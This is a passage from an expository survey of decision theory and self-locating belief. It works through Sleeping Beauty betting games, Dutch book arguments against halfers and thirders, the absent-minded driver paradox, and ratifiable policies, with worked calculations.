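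The numbers from the Left/Right game fit this (own calculation). With a fair coin and the day unknown, W is $1.50 for Left and $2 for Right, and D, the expected number of awakenings, is 1.5. Dividing W by D gives $1 for Left and $1.33 for Right, which are the values a thirder assigns to each button when she wakes.

The proof also removes two difficulties from other games. Randomising can't help, because a random choice contributes an average of what the acts it mixes would contribute. And a thirder doesn't need to predict her other acts, because they cancel. So in an additive game, her ratifiable policies are exactly those with the highest ex ante value (own inference).

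A halfer weights the same gains differently. Suppose a history contains k states with the present observation and n awakenings in total. A double halfer's credence in each matching state is proportional to P(Hₛ)/k, and a Lewisian halfer's to P(Hₛ)/n. Both give too little weight to each state in a history with many matching states. Conitzer notes that his counterexample, the Left/Right game, works however the halfer divides her credence in Tails between the two days.

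The extra division is harmless if the divisor is the same everywhere. In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Halpern (2018; early version 2004) uses a halfer's rule that conditionalises on the histories containing the present observation, as double halfers do. He proves that this rule matches thirding exactly when all those histories with nonzero probability contain the observation equally often. In such cases, a double halfer also makes the best choices in additive games. A Lewisian halfer does so whenever the histories that contain the observation all have the same number of awakenings (own inference).

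### The priors at which halfers choose badly

The thirder's thresholds in the Left/Right game are the same as the best plan's, so a halfer errs whenever the prior falls between her threshold and the thirder's. The table gives these ranges (own calculation).

| Observation | Left is best if | Double halfer errs if | Lewisian halfer errs if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, nothing more | h > 4/7 | 2/5 < h < 4/7 | 2/5 < h < 4/7 |
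| Red or blue paper | h > 4/7 | never | 2/5 < h < 4/7 |
| "Monday" | h > 2/5 | never | 1/4 < h < 2/5 |
| "Tuesday" | never | never | never |

In each of these errors, Beauty presses Left when Right would be better, because Tails leads to more awakenings and halfers give each of them too little weight. When she knows only that she is awake, the error costs 4(1 − h) − 3h = 4 − 7h dollars a run. This is almost 1.20 dollars when h is just above 2/5, 50 cents for a fair coin, and close to nothing when h is just below 4/7. The Lewisian halfer's error after hearing "Monday" costs 2 − 5h dollars, which is 50 cents if h = 0.3.

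In the two-coin case, Beauty's observation leads the double halfer into error, although the table may suggest that double halfing is safe once she observes anything specific. Beauty wakes on both days, and at each awakening Left pays 3 dollars if the coins match, while Right pays 2 if they differ. Always pressing Left is worth 1/2 × 6 = 3 dollars, compared with 1/2 × 4 = 2 for always pressing Right. After seeing either side of a coin, the double halfer presses Right and so loses a dollar per run on average. Beauty sees Heads at two awakenings if both coins landed Heads but at only one if they differ, so the double halfer's rule gives too little weight to each awakening in the matching history. The Lewisian halfer correctly presses Left, because every history has two awakenings (own calculation).

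Halpern describes a guessing game that pays once per run, which can test whether thirders do well only because the researchers pay separately for every awakening. After Tails, Beauty earns 1 dollar if she says "Tails" both times and 50 cents if she says it once, while a correct "Heads" earns 1 dollar. Halpern says that she should be indifferent between the two answers, and the ex ante value of always giving either one is 50 cents.

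This game is still additive, because each "Tails" answer contributes 50 cents. A thirder values the two answers equally, with "Heads" at 1/3 × 1 dollar and "Tails" at 2/3 × 50 cents. A halfer who follows causal decision theory values "Heads" at 50 cents and "Tails" at 25 cents. If the researchers raised the reward to 60 cents for each correct "Tails", always saying "Tails" would be worth 60 cents on Sunday, but this halfer would still say "Heads" (own calculation). Paying per run changes the thirder's choice by lowering what each answer earns, so her credence can stay the same.

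### What learning the day is worth

If the researchers tell Beauty the day before she presses a button, she can make a plan that treats Monday and Tuesday differently. With a fair coin, the best one is Left on Monday and Right on Tuesday. It earns 3 dollars after Heads and 0 + 2 = 2 dollars after Tails, so its ex ante value is

1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 2 = 2.50 dollars.

Without the announcement, the best plan was worth 2 dollars, so the announcement is worth 50 cents a run (own calculation). This agrees with the 33 cents that a thirder would pay for it at each awakening, because she expects to wake 1.5 times per run.

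For other coins, the value of the news depends on whether it changes what she does.

| Prior h | Best plan, day unknown | Best plan, day known | Gain per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/5 | Right | Right on both days | 0 |
| Between 2/5 and 4/7 | Right | Left on Monday, Right on Tuesday | 5h − 2 |
| Above 4/7 | Left | Left on Monday, Right on Tuesday | 2(1 − h) |

The gain is highest at h = 4/7, at 6/7 of a dollar, or about 86 cents. At that prior, the two buttons are equally good for a Beauty who doesn't know the day, so she has the most to gain from finding out.

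Free information can't lower the value of the best plan, because Beauty could always ignore it. But it can lower what a halfer can expect to earn. Suppose h = 0.3. A Lewisian halfer who doesn't know the day presses Right, which is the best plan and worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.80 dollars. If the researchers tell her the day, she switches to Left on Mondays, and her ex ante value falls to 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.30 dollars.

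She wouldn't foresee this when she wakes, with credences of 0.3 in Heads-Monday and 0.35 in each Tails state. By these credences, pressing Right without the news is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.40 dollars, while hearing the day first is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.60 dollars. At each awakening, she would therefore pay up to 20 cents for news that costs her 50 cents a run.

The double halfer makes the opposite mistake with the coloured paper. With a fair coin, she would pay to press Left without looking at the paper, which is worth 1.50 dollars a run. If she looked first, she would press Right, which is worth 2 dollars a run (own calculation).

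### Turning an average loss into a certain one

So far, the halfer has lost only on average. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, even though the agent finds each bet acceptable on its own. It is *diachronic* if the bets come at different times. Philosophers have used such books to argue that an agent's credences are irrational, since the agent could foresee the loss without knowing how the coin landed.

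Conitzer derives from his theorem that a thirder who follows causal decision theory is safe from every Dutch book that meets three requirements.

- *Beauty knows the bets in advance.* She learns at the start which bets she will get in which states, and she doesn't forget it.
- *The bets don't interfere.* What she accepts affects neither her later awakenings nor the outcomes of other bets.
- *The same observation brings the same bet.* Otherwise, the offer itself would help her tell the states apart.

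Bets that meet these requirements form an additive game, with any Sunday bet as an extra round. Beauty can refuse every bet, and that policy has an ex ante value of 0. A thirder's policy has the highest ex ante value available, so its value is at least 0. These bets therefore can't guarantee her a loss, because a guaranteed loss would make that value negative.

Briggs proves in another way that causal thirders are immune to Dutch books. The proof pairs the thirder with an imaginary gambler who bets once per history at odds that match the prior, and whose payoffs are each multiplied by the number of bets the thirder can expect to make. By an earlier theorem, this gambler is immune to Dutch books as long as the gambler conditionalises, and Briggs argues that the same is true of the thirder.

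Halfers who follow causal decision theory have no such protection. Hitchcock's *Beauty and the Bets* (2004) argues for 1/3 by constructing a diachronic Dutch book against them. A bookmaker sells Beauty one bet on Sunday and offers her another each time she wakes. Briggs reports these stakes, in dollars.

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Monday awakening | +10 | −10 |
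| Tuesday awakening | no bet | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

At these stakes, the halfer is indifferent to each bet, so the bookmaker adds a few cents to make her want it. She thinks Heads and Tails are equally likely both on Sunday and when she wakes, and her present act affects only the present bet, so she accepts each one. She accepts the waking bet once after Heads and twice after Tails, and loses about 5 dollars either way. A thirder values the waking bet at 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10 = −3.33 dollars and refuses it.

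The bookmaker doesn't use any information that Beauty lacks. Hitchcock has him sleep and wake on the same schedule as she does, with the same memory loss, so he can't tell the days apart either and must offer the same bet each time. The Dutch book meets all three of Conitzer's requirements. It works because the agent isn't a thirder, and the proposition's guarantee covers only thirders. Zhang, who defends halfing, accepts that the book leads halfers who follow causal decision theory to a sure loss.

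Hitchcock's Sunday bet is worth nothing on average and only moves money between the two histories so that the loss is the same in both. A fair Sunday bet can do this for any bets with a negative ex ante value, including those the halfer wrongly accepts in the Left/Right game. Trading Right for Left at each awakening gains her 3 dollars after Heads and loses her 2 + 2 = 4 dollars after Tails, an average loss of 50 cents. If she also bets 3.50 dollars on Tails at even odds on Sunday, her total is 3 − 3.50 = −0.50 dollars after Heads and −4 + 3.50 = −0.50 dollars after Tails (own calculation).

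The coin doesn't have to be fair. Suppose the chance of Heads is h, and at each awakening a halfer is offered a bet that wins (1 − h)S dollars on Heads and loses hS dollars on Tails. She considers this bet fair for any stake S. But she makes it twice on Tails, so the total ex ante value is h(1 − h)S − 2h(1 − h)S = −h(1 − h)S, and adding a suitable fair bet on Sunday makes this loss certain. Hitchcock's stakes are the case with h = 1/2 and S = 20 (own calculation).

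### Is the halfer at fault?

*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a 2008 blog post, argues that a halfer can lose in this way without being irrational. In its version, the waking bet costs 40 dollars and pays 100 if the coin landed Heads. A halfer calculates that accepting it now is worth 10 dollars more than refusing, whatever she does at the other awakening. She also expects to gain from a 65-dollar ticket that pays 140 on Tails. She accepts every bet and loses 5 dollars however the coin lands.

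The post compares Beauty's two awakenings to twins who each face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, though both do better if neither defects than if both do. Each twin can predict that the other will make the same choice, but can't change what the other chooses. According to the post, Beauty is in the same position and should accept the bet and pay the 5 dollars.

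This is a fair account of how a causal decision theorist should reason with a credence of 1/2 in Heads, but the dilemma exists only because of that credence. To a thirder, accepting the same waking bet is worth 1/3 × 60 − 2/3 × 40 = −6.67 dollars, so she refuses it at each awakening, which is also the best plan (own calculation). Beauty's choices fall short of the best plan only if she is a halfer, whereas the players in an ordinary dilemma between twins both do worse than they could even though nobody disputes their credences.

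The theorem assumes that Beauty wants to maximise her expected payoff, but people who bet repeatedly may care more about how fast their wealth grows. Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, considers a Beauty who uses the *Kelly criterion*, a rule for staking the fraction of her wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. According to Abramowitz, a thirder who does this maximises the expected growth rate and is immune to Dutch books, while halfers remain vulnerable to them.

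Conitzer's proof helps to explain this result (own calculation). Stakes that are fractions of wealth multiply, so payoffs in dollars don't add up, but their logarithms do. Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can bet a fraction f of her wealth on Tails at even odds, without learning how much she has. Her wealth is multiplied by 1 − f after Heads and by (1 + f)² after Tails, so the expected logarithm of the growth factor is

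1/2 × log(1 − f) + log(1 + f).

This is highest when f = 1/3, which is the fraction the Kelly criterion gives for a credence of 2/3 in Tails. A thirder's wealth then grows by about 9 percent per run in the long term. For a halfer's credence of 1/2, the Kelly fraction is zero, so her wealth doesn't grow.

### One bet on Sunday and one after "Monday"

*Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty* (Draper and Pust, 2008) raises serious worries about Hitchcock's argument and offers a new Dutch book argument for 1/3 that avoids them. Conitzer describes how it works against Lewis. The bookmaker sells Beauty one bet on Sunday, when her credence in Heads is 1/2, and another after she learns that it is Monday, when a Lewisian halfer's credence is 2/3. The following stakes, in dollars, would work (own example).

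| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| After "Monday" | +10 | −20 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

The Lewisian halfer values the later bet at 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0 dollars, so she would accept it if it paid a few cents more. A thirder or a double halfer has credence 1/2 in Heads by then, so she values the bet at −5 dollars and refuses.

Both the bookmaker and Beauty know that it is Monday, and she can know on Sunday exactly which bets are coming. No bet is offered on Tuesday, but the announcement already lets her tell the two days apart, so the offer gives her no new information. This book also meets all three requirements, and it guarantees a loss only for an agent to whom the theorem doesn't apply.

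It also leaves the Lewisian halfer with fewer ways out than Hitchcock's does. As Briggs explains, Beauty can make the later bet only once in each history, so an evidential decision theorist values it exactly as a causal one does. (Evidential decision theorists have Dutch books of their own to worry about, including one by Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*.)

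The Dutch book doesn't work against double halfers, so it supports a credence of 1/3 in Heads only for people who conditionalise on the day. If they also think the two Tails states equally likely, their credence in Heads becomes 1/2 after "Monday" only if it was 1/3 on waking, as in Elga's argument. A bookmaker can exploit a higher waking credence with bets like those in the table, or a lower one by reversing them (own calculation). To resist the argument, a double halfer has to defend not conditionalising on the day.

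### The case against thirders

Thirders appear not to be vulnerable to a diachronic Dutch book, although they look like an easy target too because their credence in Heads falls between Sunday and waking. *Bayesian Beauty* describes the tension between this and the well-known result that an agent can avoid these books only by planning to conditionalise, since thirders appear to violate conditionalisation.

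Halpern claimed to have a Dutch book against them. Briggs reports it with the following stakes, again leaving out the few cents that make each bet attractive.

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +15 | −15 |
| Waking bet, on Monday only | −20 | +10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

On waking, a thirder values the second bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, so she would accept it if the bookmaker added a few cents. But Hitchcock objected that this isn't a Dutch book, because her loss depends on what the bookmaker does on Tuesday. If he offers the second bet then too, she wins another 10 dollars after Tails and finishes 5 dollars ahead.

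If the bookmaker offers the bet only on Monday and Beauty knows this, she learns from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in Heads rises to 1/2, so the bet is worth −5 dollars to her and she refuses it. To make her lose for certain, he must let her expect the bet at every awakening and then not offer it on Tuesday. The book therefore fails the requirement that the same observation bring the same bet. It also works only if Beauty is wrong about which bets are coming and the bookmaker knows what day it is when she doesn't.

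Briggs thinks the real issue is whether the bets match Beauty's expectations, not what the bookmaker knows, since he could mislead her without meaning to. Briggs compares the case to that of a dealer who sells a ticket on rain when it will stay dry and a ticket on dry weather when it will rain. Anyone who is unsure about the weather and doesn't know the dealer's method can lose money this way, whatever their credences, so the loss isn't a sign that their credences are faulty.

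The bookmaker could avoid deception by openly offering exactly one waking bet per run, choosing the day at random if the coin lands Tails. Halpern describes a betting game of this kind, with an adversary who picks the awakening. A thirder then knows that she will get one offer per run whether the coin lands Heads or Tails, so her credence in Heads on receiving it is 1/2, and she turns down the bet meant to trap her (own calculation).

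Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, claims to construct a Dutch book against causal thirders in a generalised version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Korzukhin suggests that this result, together with Briggs's Dutch book against evidential thirders, could support halfing on purely decision-theoretic grounds. Alternatively, together with Hitchcock's Dutch book, it could count against causal decision theory itself, since both causal halfers and causal thirders would be exploitable. Korzukhin's diagnosis is that causal decision theory lets the values of outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence the decision.

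Conitzer's proof implies that such a book must break at least one of his three requirements if the agent is a thirder in his sense. The diagnosis suggests that the bets interfere with each other. When a causal decision theorist considers refusing one ticket, she imagines still buying the other, even if she is certain that her two answers will match. In an additive game this does no harm, because the other ticket's value cancels out of the comparison. If the bets interfere, an outcome that she is certain won't happen can determine her choice.

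An example shows how this could lead to a sure loss (my example, not Korzukhin's). Beauty is certain to wake on both days, and each time the researchers ask her to sign a contract. Signing both times costs her 1 dollar in total, signing only once costs her 3, and never signing costs nothing. If she expects to sign at the other awakening, signing now costs 1 dollar and refusing costs 3, so she signs. Always signing is therefore ratifiable even though it guarantees a 1-dollar loss, and never signing is ratifiable too. She keeps signing because of the 3-dollar penalty, which she is sure she will never pay. The researchers need no information that she lacks. Halfers and thirders have the same credences here, so such a loss counts against how she decides, not against thirding.

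## When the value of one choice depends on the others

Whether Beauty should sign the contract depends on what she does at her other awakening. Conitzer's proof about additive games doesn't cover cases like this, because her total gain isn't the sum of separate gains from each act. The best-known case is the absent-minded driver, where one choice also determines whether the driver faces the next one.

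### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a driver plans his trip home along a motorway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he takes neither, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The junctions look the same, and at the second he won't remember having passed the first. So he makes the same observation at each junction and needs one rule for both.

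Without randomising he can't get home. If he always exits, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He does better if he lets chance decide. Let p be the probability that he continues at a junction, drawn afresh each time. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the ex ante value of his policy is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

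A fair coin gives him 5/4. The best value of p is 2/3, which gives him 4/3.

Suppose he adopts this plan and comes to a junction. He reaches the first junction once on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so the expected numbers of visits per trip are 1 and 2/3. A thirder therefore has credence 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 that this is the first junction. The table gives the value of each act if he follows the plan afterwards.

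| State | Credence | Exit now | Continue now |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 3/5 | 0 | 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| Second junction | 2/5 | 4 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 8/5 | 8/5 |

Exiting and continuing are equally good, so the driver has no reason to depart from his plan, which makes it ratifiable. Piccione and Rubinstein do this calculation in their paper and call the method the "modified multiself" approach, because it treats the driver at each junction as a separate self who takes the other self's behaviour as given. But the paper became famous for a different calculation, in which the driver does want to change his plan.

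### How Piccione and Rubinstein got a paradox

The simplest version of the paradox doesn't allow randomising. At the bar, the driver sees that he should always continue and accept the motel. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting is then worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel, so he wants to exit. But if he is someone who exits, he can't have passed the first junction, so he must be there now and should continue.

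His tastes haven't changed, and he has learned nothing new, because he already knew at the bar that he would reach a junction. Under one principle, he should keep to a plan that was the best available when he made it, but under another he should maximise expected payoff at every moment, given what he then believes. Piccione and Rubinstein find it paradoxical that the two principles conflict.

Randomising doesn't remove the conflict if the driver may choose a new rule at the junction for the rest of his trip. Let him have credence 3/5 that this is the first junction, as the plan of continuing with probability 2/3 implies. If he now switches to continuing with probability p, here and at any later junction, he expects

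3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 9/5. Keeping to 2/3 gives only 8/5, so he wants to exit more often than he had planned. The only policy he would never want to switch from is exiting with probability 5/9. Judged from the bar, that policy is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, less than tossing a fair coin (own calculation).

The extra 1/5 comes from combining two rules. If the driver is at the second junction, he got there under the old rule, where he often continues, and he would now apply a new rule, where he often exits. At the bar, he would have liked to plan this combination, but he couldn't because he can't tell the junctions apart.

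### The reply from Aumann, Hart and Perry

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) agree that the driver's considerations at the bar differ from those on the road, but deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that at a junction the driver controls only what he does there, and that he can coordinate his two choices only at the bar. He also knows that any reasoning that persuades him at one junction would persuade him at the other. So he should take his behaviour at the other junction as fixed when he compares exiting with continuing, and accept only an answer that he could give at both, which leads back to 2/3.

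Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) weren't persuaded. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, they ask why a driver should think that changing his act now is a single event and no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. A causal decision theorist can grant that the change is evidence and still hold the other act fixed, as with Beauty's two tickets.

Several other replies arrive at 2/3. Itzhak Gilboa replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may be the first to act. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this game has a second equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, which the driver can't achieve with any rule. Joseph Halpern lets the driver reconsider only at the first junction, where his prospects are the same as they were at the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to make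 sense of, since a driver who confirms his plan could also be at the second.

They also propose a test in which a computer program picks the driver's act at each junction, and he then types Y to accept or N to erase the program. If he types N, a new program takes over and continues with a fixed probability at this junction and any later one. They think a rational driver should type Y whatever the new program does. But if the old program continues with probability 2/3 and the new one with probability 1/3, a driver who expects to have typed Y before gets an expected value of 9/5 from typing N and 8/5 from typing Y.

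The driver is right to be tempted, because the keyboard gives him something he didn't have before (own calculation). Once he has typed N at the first junction, the new program remembers it for him at the second. If he types N with probability n whenever the program asks, the trip is worth

n × 1 + (1 − n) × 2/3 × (3n + 2(1 − n)) = 4/3 + n/3 − 2n²/3.

The 1 is the value of the whole trip under the new program, and the 3 and 2 are the values of the second junction under the new and old programs. The total reaches its maximum of 11/8, slightly more than 4/3, at n = 1/4. So a driver with this keyboard should have planned at the bar to use it sometimes. The test changes the decision problem, and it doesn't show that causal reasoning undermines the best plan in the original one.

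Aumann and colleagues say less about a driver who can't randomise. As in the simplest version of the paradox, he wants to depart from either fixed plan, so neither is ratifiable. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Aumann and colleagues don't find this version particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves think the paradox appears here in full strength, because a theory of rational choice should work with whatever options the agent has. That seems right, and it leaves a gap in Aumann and colleagues' reply.

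### Why Schwarz thinks halfers have no paradox

Even when the driver randomises, his estimate of the trip's value rises from 4/3 at the bar to 8/5 at a junction, though he is following the same plan. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern with pointing out that he would consider 4/3 a fair price for the trip before setting out, but would refuse to give it up for that sum once on the road.

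In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) accept that absent-mindedness can change probabilities when no new information arrives. At the bar, the driver's probability of leaving at the first exit is 1/3. At a junction, a thirder assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first one, so the probability of leaving at the first exit becomes 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5. It falls because trips that pass the first exit contain two junctions, and a thirder therefore counts them twice. These are also the trips that pay (own calculation).

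Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, concludes that the trouble lies with thirding. A halfer keeps the prior over histories, which here is 1/3 for the first exit, 2/9 for home and 4/9 for the motel, so the trip is still worth 2/9 × 4 + 4/9 × 1 = 4/3. Schwarz shows that the same holds for every coin. If a coin makes the driver continue with probability b, a halfer at a junction values using it at 4b − 3b², exactly as at the bar. A thirder who assumes that he uses the same coin everywhere values it at

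(8b − 6b²)/(1 + b),

which is highest at b ≈ 0.53 and not at 2/3.

To get this agreement, the halfer has to accept two problems, one of which concerns the coin. If the coin tells the driver to continue with probability b = 2/3, a halfer's credence that this is the first junction is 1 − b/2 = 2/3. Conditional on this being the first junction, Schwarz's formulas give the halfer a credence of only b/(2 − b) = 1/2 that the coin will tell him to continue, even though he knows the coin's bias and nobody has tossed it yet. Lewis faced the same problem with Beauty's credence after she learns that it is Monday.

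The other concerns causal decision theory. The driver gets 4b − 3b² only if he assumes that the coin he picks now is the one he uses at every junction. This assumption is natural for an evidential decision theorist, but Schwarz, in an unfinished draft, is unsure whether a causal decision theorist may make it. If the driver's other choice is held fixed, Schwarz's formula implies that he should exit for certain when he expects to continue with a probability above about 0.74, and continue for certain when he expects a lower probability.

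A causal halfer who uses the formula of Cooper and colleagues, which takes the coin's actual bias once the state is given, also has reason to depart from the best plan (own calculation). With p = 2/3, he values exiting at 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 and continuing at 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3. His only ratifiable policy is to continue with probability (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.743, which is worth about 1.316 when evaluated from the bar. That is less than 0.02 below the value of the best plan, but the claim that halfers have no paradox still holds only for those who evaluate choices as evidential decision theorists do.

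### Why every best policy is ratifiable

A causal thirder would also be satisfied with the best plan if the payoffs were not 0, 4 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in any finite decision problem where the agent can randomise, a policy with the highest ex ante value is ratifiable for a causal decision theorist with thirder credences. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) builds on a later treatment of this result by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022).

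The idea of the proof is to change the policy very slightly and see how its ex ante value responds. In outline:

1. Take a policy π and an observation o. Suppose π sometimes does b on observing o, and let a be another available act. Move a small probability ε from b to a at every state with observation o.
2. At a given visit to such a state, the agent now does a instead of b with probability ε. The chance that this happens at two visits in the same history is of order ε², so for small ε it hardly matters.
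3. The change in ex ante value is therefore approximately ε times the sum, over all states s with observation o, of E[#(s)] × (value of a at s − value of b at s). Both values assume that the agent follows π afterwards.
4. Let N be the expected number of times the agent observes o. A thirder's credence in s is E[#(s)]/N, so the sum in step 3 equals N × (U(a, π) − U(b, π)), where U is the causal value of an act.
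5. If π isn't ratifiable, then for some o it gives positive probability to an act b that is causally worse than some a. The change in step 3 is then positive for small enough ε, so π wasn't the best policy.

The causal gain from an act is thus the derivative, or rate of change, of ex ante value, divided by N. At the best policy, no small shift in the probabilities increases ex ante value.

We can check this with the driver's numbers (own calculation). If he continues with probability p, then N = 1 + p. Continuing now is worth ((4 − 3p) + p)/(1 + p) and exiting is worth 4p/(1 + p), so the gain from continuing is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The derivative of 4p − 3p² is 4 − 6p, as the proof requires, and it is zero at p = 2/3. Raising p by ε changes the value by exactly (4 − 6p)ε − 3ε². The last term comes from trips on which both choices change, and a causal decision theorist leaves it out because a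 single act can't change both.

Step 4 would fail with halfer credences, because they aren't proportional to the expected counts. In additive games the exact change has no ε² term, so every local improvement is also an overall improvement, which is why thirders did so well there.

Schwarz objects that the answer of Aumann and colleagues works only for particular numbers, and that it gives no solution if the first exit also leads to a motel worth 1. The theorem implies that this objection can't be right. With the motel at the first exit, the ex ante value is (1 − p) + 4p(1 − p) + p² = 1 + 3p − 3p², which is highest at p = 1/2. At that p, a thirder has credence 2/3 in being at the first junction, so exiting is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, and continuing is worth 2/3 × 5/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2 (own calculation).

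Schwarz has a better objection. If the driver is sure that he continues with probability 2/3, every option is worth 8/5 to him, including exiting for certain, so it is unclear why he should be sure that he will use the 2/3 coin. Causal decision theory permits the best plan here but gives him no reason to carry it out. Remembering that he chose the plan at the bar may make him confident, as it could for Beauty, but then the planning, rather than causal decision theory, explains why he follows the plan.

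### Ratifiable policies that aren't the best

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0, and the end of the road 2. The ex ante value of continuing with probability p is (1 − p) + 2p², so the driver should continue at both junctions, but three policies are ratifiable (own calculation).

| Probability of continuing | Credence in first junction | Exit now | Continue now | Ex ante value |
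|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

A driver who always exits is sure that he is at the first junction. If he continued just this once, he would exit at the next one and get 0, so he exits and gets 1. He would need to change both choices to get 2, but he considers only one at a time. The middle policy is ratifiable even though it has the lowest expected payoff, because the derivative of the expected payoff is zero at that minimum.

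The jump from 4/3 to 8/5 can similarly keep a thirder on the worse of two ratifiable policies. Suppose the payoffs are again 0, 4 and 1, and at each junction someone offers the driver 1.50 to end the trip. If his policy is to refuse and continue with probability 2/3, he values carrying on at 1.60 and refuses, so the policy is ratifiable. But when he plans at the bar, that policy is worth only 1.33, while always accepting is also ratifiable and is worth 1.50 (own example).

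An evidential decision theorist with double-halfer credences avoids this problem in all these cases, because they change the act at every matching state at once. They can still settle on a worse policy when the choices follow different observations. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a player who chooses left or right twice. She knows which choice she is facing, but forgets the first before making the second. Two lefts pay 1, two rights pay 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. If she expects to choose left at the other stage, left is best at this one under both causal and evidential decision theory. This holds however large the payoff for two rights is, so a policy that passes the test can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

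### Three Awakenings and the Waking Game

In Conitzer's *Three Awakenings*, which has no coin toss, the researchers wake Beauty on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, erasing her memory each time. At each awakening she presses Left or Right, and her total payment depends on how often she presses Right.

| Times she presses Right | Payment in dollars |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 300 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 |

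Suppose Beauty is certain that her other two presses match each other. Pressing Right this time raises her payment from 200 to 300 dollars if both are Left, and from 0 to 100 if both are Right. She gains 100 dollars either way, so she presses Right. She does this every time and gets 100 dollars, but she would have got 200 by pressing Left every time.

Everyone gives each of the three days a credence of 1/3, and the payments don't depend on the day. So, as with the contract, Beauty's poor result comes from how she decides, not from her self-locating credences.

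Conitzer designed the game as a response to Shaw's *Waking Game*, which does involve a coin. Beauty wakes on Monday if a fair coin lands Heads, and from Monday to Thursday if it lands Tails. After Heads, Left pays 400 dollars and Right pays 200. After Tails, the researchers make a single payment for all four days:

- 200 dollars if she always presses Right, or presses Left on Monday and Right on at least one later day;
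- 100 dollars if she always presses Left, or presses Right on Monday and Left on at least one later day.

A thirder has credence 1/5 in Heads, 1/5 in Tails-Monday and 3/5 in the later Tails days. Shaw forbids randomising and has Beauty believe that people in her position always act the same way each time. If she expects to press Left at any other awakening, a causal thirder calculates

- Left now: 1/5 × 400 + 1/5 × 100 + 3/5 × 100 = 160 dollars;
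- Right now: 1/5 × 200 + 1/5 × 100 + 3/5 × 200 = 180 dollars.

If she expects to press Right elsewhere, pressing Left is worth 180 and pressing Right is worth 200. She therefore presses Right in both cases and gets 200 dollars whichever way the coin lands. Always pressing Left is worth 1/2 × 400 + 1/2 × 100 = 250.

These results don't contradict the theorem. Always pressing Left isn't ratifiable in either game, but it is the best policy only for a Beauty who can't randomise. If she can press Right with some probability r at each awakening, her other presses may no longer match (own calculation).

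In Three Awakenings, let D be the chance that her other two presses match. Pressing Right at this awakening gains 100 dollars if they match and loses 300 if they don't, so the expected gain is 100D − 300(1 − D) = 400D − 300. This is zero when D = 3/4. Since D = 1 − 2r(1 − r), that happens when r is about 0.15 or 0.85.

In the Waking Game, let S be the chance, after Tails, that her other three presses all match. Pressing Right instead of Left loses 200 dollars after Heads. On Tails-Monday it loses 100 if the other presses don't all match, and on a later Tails day it gains 100 if they do. The expected gain is

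1/5 × (−200) + 1/5 × (−100)(1 − S) + 3/5 × 100S = 80S − 60,

which is zero when S = 3/4. Here S = 1 − 3r(1 − r), so r is about 0.09 or 0.91. Always pressing Right makes D and S equal to 1, so it is ratifiable in both games as well.

| Game | Ratifiable probabilities of Right | Ex ante values in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Three Awakenings | 0.15, 0.85, 1 | 221, 79, 100 |
| Waking Game | 0.09, 0.91, 1 | 252, 198, 200 |

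In each game, the first policy is the best, better even than always pressing Left. So a causal thirder who can randomise can follow the best policy in Shaw's game, although she may instead settle on one of the two worse ones. If she can't randomise, always pressing Right is the only policy that passes the test.

### How hard it is to find these policies

In these small games, a few lines of algebra are enough to find every ratifiable policy. Larger games need a computer, and the theorem suggests starting with any policy and repeatedly moving probability towards acts with a higher causal value. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the ratifiable policies of a causal thirder are exactly the *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points* of the ex ante value, where no small permitted change in the probabilities increases the value at first order. Standard hill-climbing methods can therefore search for them. A best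 policy always exists and is one of these points, so there is always at least one ratifiable policy.

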